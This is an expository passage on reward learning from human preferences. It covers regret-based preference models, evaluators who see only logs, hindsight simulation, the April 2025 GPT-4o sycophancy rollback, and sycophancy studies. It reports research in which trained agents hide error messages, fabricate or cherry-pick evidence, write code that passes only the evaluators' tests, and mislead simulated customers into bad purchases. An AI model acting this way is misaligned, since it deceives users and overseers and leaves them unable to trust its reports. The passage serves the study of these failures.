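The researchers then fitted rewards to the choices and trained a policy on each reward. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 choices, regret reached that level more often. The setup favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips only to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced driving worse than random moves.

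Participants knew the rewards, which makes regret easier to judge than it would be in most real tasks. But the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most positions, and regret still performed better.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people compare regret, developers who assume they compare partial return misread the data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the numbers these developers fit approximate the optimal advantage of each action, which is the expected total reward from taking that action minus the expected total from taking the best one. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the van example, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, although the true reward of both is −1.

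This mistake does no harm if the fitted numbers are exact. Knox and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the sum of the advantages is also best under the true reward. Training can also be faster, because each step's number immediately reflects whether the step was good.

Fitted rewards are never exact, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every reward is too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose the rewards fitted for a delivery van are all 1.5 too high. A step towards the destination then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so the van gains a point each time it goes back and forth, and a policy that maximises the score never reaches the destination. If the rewards were only 0.5 too high, going back and forth would still lose points and the van would make the delivery. If the rewards are too low, they can make a policy end a task that it should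 continue.

In 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, Knox and colleagues fitted scores to simulated choices based on regret. They compared policies that treated these scores as rewards with policies that took the highest-scoring action in each position. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which approach would do better from whether the best loop gained or lost points and whether the ideal policy ended the task. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with each further step worth 0, partly corrects the zero point of the scores.

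Chatbot training mostly avoids the problem because it scores one answer at a time rather than adding up scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues argue that this practice makes more sense if the scores are advantages. If they were rewards, developers would need a reason to ignore the later turns, but an advantage already takes them into account. On that reading, the score measures how much worse an answer is than the best possible answer to the same prompt, so the best answer scores 0 whether the prompt is about chemotherapy or a birthday card.

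### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can change the preference model to fit people, or try to get people to answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the van game. They gave some participants information or training designed to make them compare clips by partial return, gave others the equivalent for regret, and gave a control group neither.

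| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people on the van game, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Showing people the numbers works, but developers can't do it in practice because they would already need to know the reward. Training people is more realistic. The failure in the new game may be due to fatigue, since participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, since the regret model fitted untrained people in that game better than the partial-return model fitted people trained to use partial return.

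Rewording the question is the easiest intervention, but its effects are hard to predict. Compared with a neutral question about which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed another question to make people focus on expected outcomes. In a version of the game with random teleportation, it significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

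Closer agreement with a model didn't always lead to a better reward. People trained to use partial return gave answers that fitted the model well, but the rewards learned from them performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. They suggest collecting answers based on both partial return and regret, because the first kind shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it and the second shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

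Most groups had nine or ten people, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The method also assumes that instructions change how people express their preferences without changing what they care about. That assumption is plausible in a game where the researchers supply the rewards, but it is much harder to check for real users.

### Evaluators who see only a log

Both models of clips assume the annotator can see what happened. But software agents often do much of their work out of sight, and the evaluator sees only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns in this case, which it calls partial observability.

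They assume that the evaluator reads a log $o$, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the log by its expected reward under that belief. If $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to a sequence of events $s$, and $G(s)$ is the total reward of that sequence, then

$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s), \qquad P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar{G}(o) - \bar{G}(o'))\big).$$

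This is the Bradley–Terry model with believed reward in place of actual reward. A developer who fits an ordinary reward model to unlimited comparisons will recover $\bar{G}$, up to a constant, and training will then favour the behaviour that produces the best-looking logs. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

We can see the consequences in a simplified version of one of their examples. An agent has finished the first part of a job, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or attempt the second part, which brings the total to 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. It can also switch off error messages before attempting the second part. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and brings the total to −5, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures even more than open ones. A log that doesn't mention the second part could therefore mean that the agent stopped or that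 it hid a failure. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log.

| | True reward (success 50%) | Believed reward (suspicion 50%) | True reward (success 10%) | Believed reward (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first part | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempt the second part openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt it with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

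When the attempt succeeds half the time and the evaluator thinks a silent log is 50% likely to conceal a failure, the best policy is to attempt the second part openly. But RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, because hiding them has a higher believed reward. The evaluator scores an open failure as −4 and a silent log as −2, the average of 1 and −5. RLHF would favour the open policy only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure.

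Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a run's overestimation error as the amount by which believed reward exceeds actual reward, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if its average overestimation error and average believed reward are both higher. In the example, the error is 1.5 points for the policy that hides errors and zero for the open one. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

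If success is unlikely and the evaluator is very suspicious, the agent ought to stop after the first part. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator will probably take for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an open attempt that will probably fail and loses 3.5 points, because a visible failure looks better to the evaluator than a silent log. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the average underestimation error (the amount by which actual reward exceeds believed reward) but also lowers actual reward. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week and leaves no time to plan the next.

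"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the same events always produce the same log, then whenever RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, the mistake involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, average believed reward minus average actual reward equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference must be larger for the selected policy than for the best one, so either overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation is lower, which is overjustification.

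An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average. For example, if the agent always attempts the second part and hides its errors, they would realise that a silent log means it failed. But evaluators would have to update their beliefs as fast as training changes the policy, which is unrealistic.

### Human evaluators with limited time

Something similar to the example above happens with real evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10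 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run tests.

The evaluators could read everything they needed but didn't have time to check it all. For the reading task, the researchers trained models on two rewards, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena.

| | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
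|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved outputs more readily and made more mistakes. On the reading task, which had only two options, evaluators of the model in the first column did worse than chance. That model's reward came from judgements made without a time limit, so careful training labels did not prevent mistakes by the hurried evaluators who judged its outputs later.

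Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent but false arguments. On the programming task, the models wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation when the trained models are compared with the model before RLHF.

The programming result is weaker evidence about comparisons, because the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer errors, but their remaining errors could be harder to spot.

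Detecting the problem automatically also proved difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If a developer knew what evaluators believed on seeing each log, they could try to work backwards from believed reward to actual reward. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, even when the logs are ambiguous.

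In a second example, the log mentions errors but not successes. The first part of the job is worth 1 point, and a log that is silent about the second part means either that the agent skipped it or that it succeeded. The evaluator gives success a probability of 10%, and their choices show that such a log has a believed reward of 1.5. Other runs leave no ambiguity. Doing nothing is worth 0, failing at the second part alone is worth −1, and completing the first part before failing at the second is worth 0. The first part alone must therefore be worth 1, if the rewards for separate steps add up. The developer can then solve

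$$1.5 = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times x$$

and find that a run in which both parts succeed is worth 6 points, the correct value.

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs isn't enough in the earlier example with hidden errors. A successful attempt produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. From the evaluator's choices, a developer can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, true values of 11 and 11 lead to the same choices as −9 for a success with error messages left on and 31 for a success with them switched off. A developer who settled on the second pair would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

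The general condition is that no change to the rewards, other than adding a constant to every run's total, may leave the believed reward of every log unchanged. In the notation of Lang and colleagues,

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\},$$

where $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of the steps in each run, and $\mathbf{B}$ averages these totals over the evaluator's beliefs about each log. If the condition fails, more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

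Lang and colleagues simulated four situations, two from each example. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. That version failed in the case with 50% success and 50% suspicion, where the agent still hid its errors. In the case with 10% success, the comparisons didn't fully determine the reward either, and the researchers attributed the good result to luck.

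The simulations gave the developer the evaluator's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, in situations that meet the condition, small errors in the developer's estimate of these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But the developer still has to get that estimate, and choices alone aren't enough, because an evaluator who prefers silent logs may trust the agent to have done the work or may not care whether it did.

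Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge a few features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In an early OpenAI experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the developer knows that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, the developer can treat the approval as approval of grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

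This approach requires evaluators' beliefs to vary enough. If evaluators always assume that a program which passes its visible tests also handles unusual inputs, their feedback can't show how much they value each feature separately. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

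Lang and Forré also show that the developer doesn't need an exact list of the evaluator's features. A richer set works if a linear formula can translate it into the evaluator's features in a way that matches the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. Their suggestion would require the model to represent both what actually happened and what a person would mistakenly believe about a log.

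## Approval given before the consequences are known: a simulated shop and ChatGPT in April 2025

When correcting for an evaluator's beliefs is too hard, delaying the feedback can help. A customer who has just finished chatting with a shopping assistant doesn't know whether the recommended television has the right resolution, but will find out after unpacking it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of feedback matters by training shopping assistants on comparisons that customers made either straight after the chat or after learning what they had bought. Unlike an evaluator with an incomplete log file, customers who compare straight after the chat have seen the whole conversation, but they don't yet know how the purchase will turn out.

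### A shop with simulated customers

Each simulated shop sells one kind of product, such as televisions or dishwashers, and stocks three items. An item has a price and eight features, though the listing sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. The assistant sees the full listing, while the customer sees at most the prices. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. After the chat, the customer buys one item or leaves.

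Liang and colleagues define true utility by what the customer ends up with:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the item fails the requirement}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of any item that meets it}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the item meets it}\end{cases}$$

In one shop, television A costs \$1,860, B costs \$1,010 and C costs \$1,438. A and C have 8K resolution, and the listing for B doesn't give a resolution. If B turns out not to have 8K, buying C scores 1, buying A scores 0.77, buying nothing scores 0 and buying B scores −1. An assistant that had learned from immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it.

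A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the training feedback in place of people. Playing a customer, it chatted with the assistants of two shops and then chose the one with the more satisfactory service, so the data were pairwise comparisons. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. To compare the simulated customers with real people, they asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B's judgments matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote doesn't show how divided people were.

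During training on immediate feedback, customers' ratings rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

| Training method and feedback | Customers' rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, after learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
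| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, after learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 is much worse than sending every customer away. At least 71% of customers must have bought something without the feature they had asked for, because only those purchases score below zero and none scores below −1. The positive figure of 0.18 is limited partly by shops where no item meets the requirement, since the best possible score there is 0. Liang and colleagues found the same conflict between ratings and utility when they replaced the shop with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

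As with the log files, immediate feedback measures believed reward, which here is the utility the customer expects after the chat. An assistant can raise it by helping the customer make a better purchase or by making a bad purchase sound good. The second is easier because it works even when the shop has nothing suitable to sell. Hindsight feedback measures $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U]$, the expected utility when the facts $s$, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, come from a source $P$ that the chat can't influence, so only a better purchase raises it.

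### Letting customers see the outcome first

Collecting feedback after real outcomes would be slow, and for medical or financial advice it would mean letting people come to harm. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. The customer chats with the assistants of two shops.
2. The customer decides what to buy in each shop, if anything.
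3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, for example that the television has only 4K resolution. The developer can keep the chat out of its input, so that the assistant's claims don't affect the prediction.
4. The customer, now knowing the outcomes, says which shop was better.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these comparisons with DPO or PPO, as usual.

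The results above come from a version in which customers learn only about the item they bought, which the researchers call partial hindsight. An assistant can then leave out a better option without the customer finding out. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at \$950 and \$770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the first. The customer bought it, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain about the purchase, which had a utility of 0.81. With full hindsight, the customer would also have learned about the other items and discovered the omission.

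The effects carried over to other tasks, although the training covered only shopping. On the tests for made-up facts in the TrustLLM benchmark, average accuracy was 44% for the original Llama-3-8B, 43% after training on immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight.

To see how real customers would react, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Each had one shopping task and used an assistant that had learned from either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and the assistant gave prewritten answers. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep the item.

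| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer could not have learned from those ratings which one was better. The differences in the other rows are large for a study of this size. But the study covered only ten scenarios, and participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had given them, whereas people spending their own money might have asked more questions.

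### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Consequences are easy to simulate in the shop because the listing contains most of the facts. Advice about a career or a marriage comes with no listing, so the world model will often be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do limited damage as long as they don't depend on what the assistant wrote, since the assistant then gains nothing by misleading the customer. When they used Llama-2-7B as its own world model in place of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, true utility under PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18, a difference within the margin of error. Both figures are far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

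This argument works for random errors. If the world model reverses one outcome in ten, a purchase worth 1 gets an average score of 0.8 and a purchase worth −1 gets −0.8. The gap shrinks, but the good purchase still scores higher.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the world model always predicts long battery life for expensive laptops. The assistant can't change that prediction, but it can send customers to the expensive laptops and be rewarded for the simulated outcomes. Keeping the chat out of the world model's input doesn't help, because the chat still determines what the customer buys, so training would favour advice whose outcomes the world model overrates.

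A simulation may also stop too early. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting it off after $N$ steps changes the difference in total reward between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier, and $\bar r-\underline r$ is the range of possible rewards per step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the range is 1, the possible error is 9 when the evaluator sees almost nothing of the future and 0.05 after 50 steps. The result is useful for deciding how far ahead to look, but it assumes that the outcomes shown are the true ones.

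Even with perfect hindsight, comparing results is a poor way to judge gambles, as it was for clips. Suppose one adviser recommends an investment with a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10, for an average of −0.1, and another recommends doing nothing, which is worth 0. Someone who compares the two after seeing what happened will prefer the first adviser 90% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model will score the investment 2.2 above doing nothing. If the comparisons are noisy, with a choice precision of 1, the investment still wins about 66% of them. Evaluators would do better if they saw many simulated outcomes of each recommendation together, because they could weigh the rare large loss against the frequent small gains.

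### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

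OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including measures of whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback had probably increased the sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

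A modest change in weights can have a large effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the frank answer leads by $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 3=0.2$. With 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, the policy trained with 20% on thumbs gives the frank answer about 7 times as often as the flattering one, and the policy trained with 30% does the reverse.

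OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, in which a small share of users tries the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped to cause it.

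OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before release, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, and give more weight to expert testers even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is closer to hindsight feedback, but the buyer of the \$950 dishwasher would also have reported it.

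The account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. It gives no figures and doesn't report the effect of removing the thumbs signal alone, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs. Thumbs also aren't pairwise comparisons, because each one rates a single answer. An A/B test compares how two groups of users behave. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the things its A/B tests can measure, but it doesn't report what they showed in this case. The incident is evidence about pairwise data only by analogy, because thumbs and pairwise comparisons both record approval before the user has acted on the answer.

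### Do people choose the answer that agrees with them?

Some evidence is closer to pairwise data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases got thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that was more harmful in these ways.

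A preference model's scores are only indirect evidence of what annotators prefer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three versions of the same model and choose which one they would most like to continue with. One version agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, and the labels didn't reveal which was which. Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%. Under the extension of Bradley–Terry to three or more options, the sycophantic version would beat its closest rival 69% of the time and score about 0.8 higher, so a developer who trained on these choices would be training the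 model to agree with users.

The participants were much more like the ordinary users who vote in products such as Arena than like professional annotators with a rulebook. A labeler who has to check facts may well behave differently.

### Does flattery leave people worse off?

People may like agreement without being harmed by it. Three recent sets of experiments measured both liking and harm, and the results depend heavily on what the flattering model was compared with.

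Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read about quarrels from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour, and imagined being the person the forum had judged to be at fault. They then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds.

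In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger, at 1.5 to 2.0 points and 1.0 to 1.5 points respectively. Yet participants in the live experiment rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. Telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of the answer but didn't protect them from its influence.

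The size of the preference is hard to interpret because the alternative was so harsh. In the live experiment, one model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, in the preprint of the same title). Most people would probably prefer the first model, and might like a tactful but honest one better still. The researchers left out a neutral model because users tended to take neutral answers as agreement. They also had only the user's side of the live conversations and had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so it is unclear who was at fault, and some of the users who became surer of themselves may have been right.

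Ibrahim and colleagues did compare the sycophantic model with a neutral one, and over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic model said they felt more understood by it, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral model. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The effect on satisfaction was small, and the measure was secondary, though preregistered. The researchers had also picked topics where agreement was likely to do harm.

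Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

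The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas flattery that pushed people further in the direction they already favoured should have widened the gap. It also made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on the gap between the two groups, so the extra flattery seems to have cancelled a benefit.

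People also liked the extra flattery slightly less. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is weakly significant, but they are in the opposite direction from those in the other two studies.

| | The flattering model's rival | Which did people prefer? | Measured cost of flattery |
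|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (live experiment) | A model that disapproves of the user's actions | The flattering one | More certainty of being right, less willingness to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral model and a challenging one | The flattering one | Slightly lower satisfaction with social life than with the neutral model |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot | The ordinary one, by a little | Loss of the chatbot's moderating effect |

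The three results fit together if people want a certain amount of agreement and ordinary chatbots already provide it. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. This is evidence against Cheng and colleagues' fear that competition for users will make models ever more flattering. It doesn't show that the current level is harmless, especially for personal conflicts, which the 30 tasks did not cover.

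### Mistakes and choices people stand by

A person who picks a flattering answer may be making a mistake or getting what they want. The comparison looks the same in both cases, but only a mistake is a reason to overrule the person. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the person would make the same choice if they knew its consequences.

By this test, many choices in the shop were mistakes. Customers wanted a particular feature, the assistant told them they were getting it, and they wanted their money back when they found out it was missing. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study also came to regret sending personal messages that Claude wrote for them, and later said things like "it wasn't me".

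The choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment are harder to classify. People who picked the sycophantic model tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day could make that choice with full knowledge of its effects and never regret it. The experiment didn't test whether people would still choose the model after learning that it might make their friends seem less satisfying. Sharma and colleagues likewise acknowledge that when users rate conversations highly after handing over their decisions, the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer.

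Cheng and colleagues' participants look more like people making a mistake. They described the sycophantic model as objective about as often as the critical one, so they seem to have thought they were getting an impartial opinion. At the end of the live experiment, the researchers told everyone whether their model had been set up to agree or disagree, but they had already collected the ratings. Asking participants for a second rating at that point would have been an easy way to get hindsight feedback.

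Later approval is a weaker test when the answer changes what the person believes. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that he was right in a quarrel with a friend, so he doesn't apologise and the friendship ends. If asked a year later, he may still say the advice was good. The customer with the wrong television can check the resolution and see that the assistant misled them, but the man has nothing similar to check. He may take his friend's silence as further proof that the friend was at fault.

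## Annotators who contradict their own answers

Some annotators have no settled opinion of a reply. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found someone who rated the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. Reward models are trained as if each of these numbers were evidence of what the reply is worth. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that answers like these often reflect no preference at all, and that developers should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine people's answers. They draw on older research into opinion surveys and gambling.

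### Answers without an opinion

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse found that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did, which should not have happened if they had gradually changed their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered at random, and he called the random answers non-attitudes. On his account, only about 30% of people had a real opinion, and half of the other 70% repeated their answer by luck, which together make up the 65%.

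A reward model can't distinguish non-attitudes from weak preferences. Suppose 30% of annotators always choose answer A over answer B and the other 70% guess. A wins 65% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry scores it 0.62 above B. The score would be the same if every annotator mildly preferred A and chose it 65% of the time. Asking everyone twice would separate the two cases, because 65% of annotators would repeat their choice in the first case and about 55% in the second.

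### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People who do have an opinion may form it only when asked, and how the question is asked can then affect the answer. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, demonstrated it with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. Both are worth just under \$4 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

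The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. When students chose the riskier bet, they later put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. The students weren't indifferent between the bets. On a four-point scale of preference strength, their ratings averaged 3.10 for choices of the safer bet that they later contradicted and 3.06 for those they stuck to.

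Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the amount they could win influences them less.

Random slips can't easily explain this pattern. Suppose each person has one true favourite in each pair and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. If everyone slips at the same rate, and less than half the time, the bet most people choose must also be the one most people price higher. In a version with real money, 14 students who could reconsider each answer twice chose the safer bet 57% of the time but priced the riskier one higher 70% of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same kind of reversal among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

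These findings bear on the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected to measure preference strength. Their annotators put a price on getting the better answer instead of the worse one, so the price couldn't contradict the choice, but it may still have depended on the amount they started from. Whitfill and Slocum also asked for the most a person would pay, which seems the safer question. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices, using a larger set of bets, the reversal rate among people who had chosen the safer bet was 51% instead of 83%.

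### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets of ratings rather than the pairwise choices that most reward models use. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots about topics of their choice and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the slider hid the underlying 1-to-100 score so that people wouldn't anchor on particular numbers. For the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

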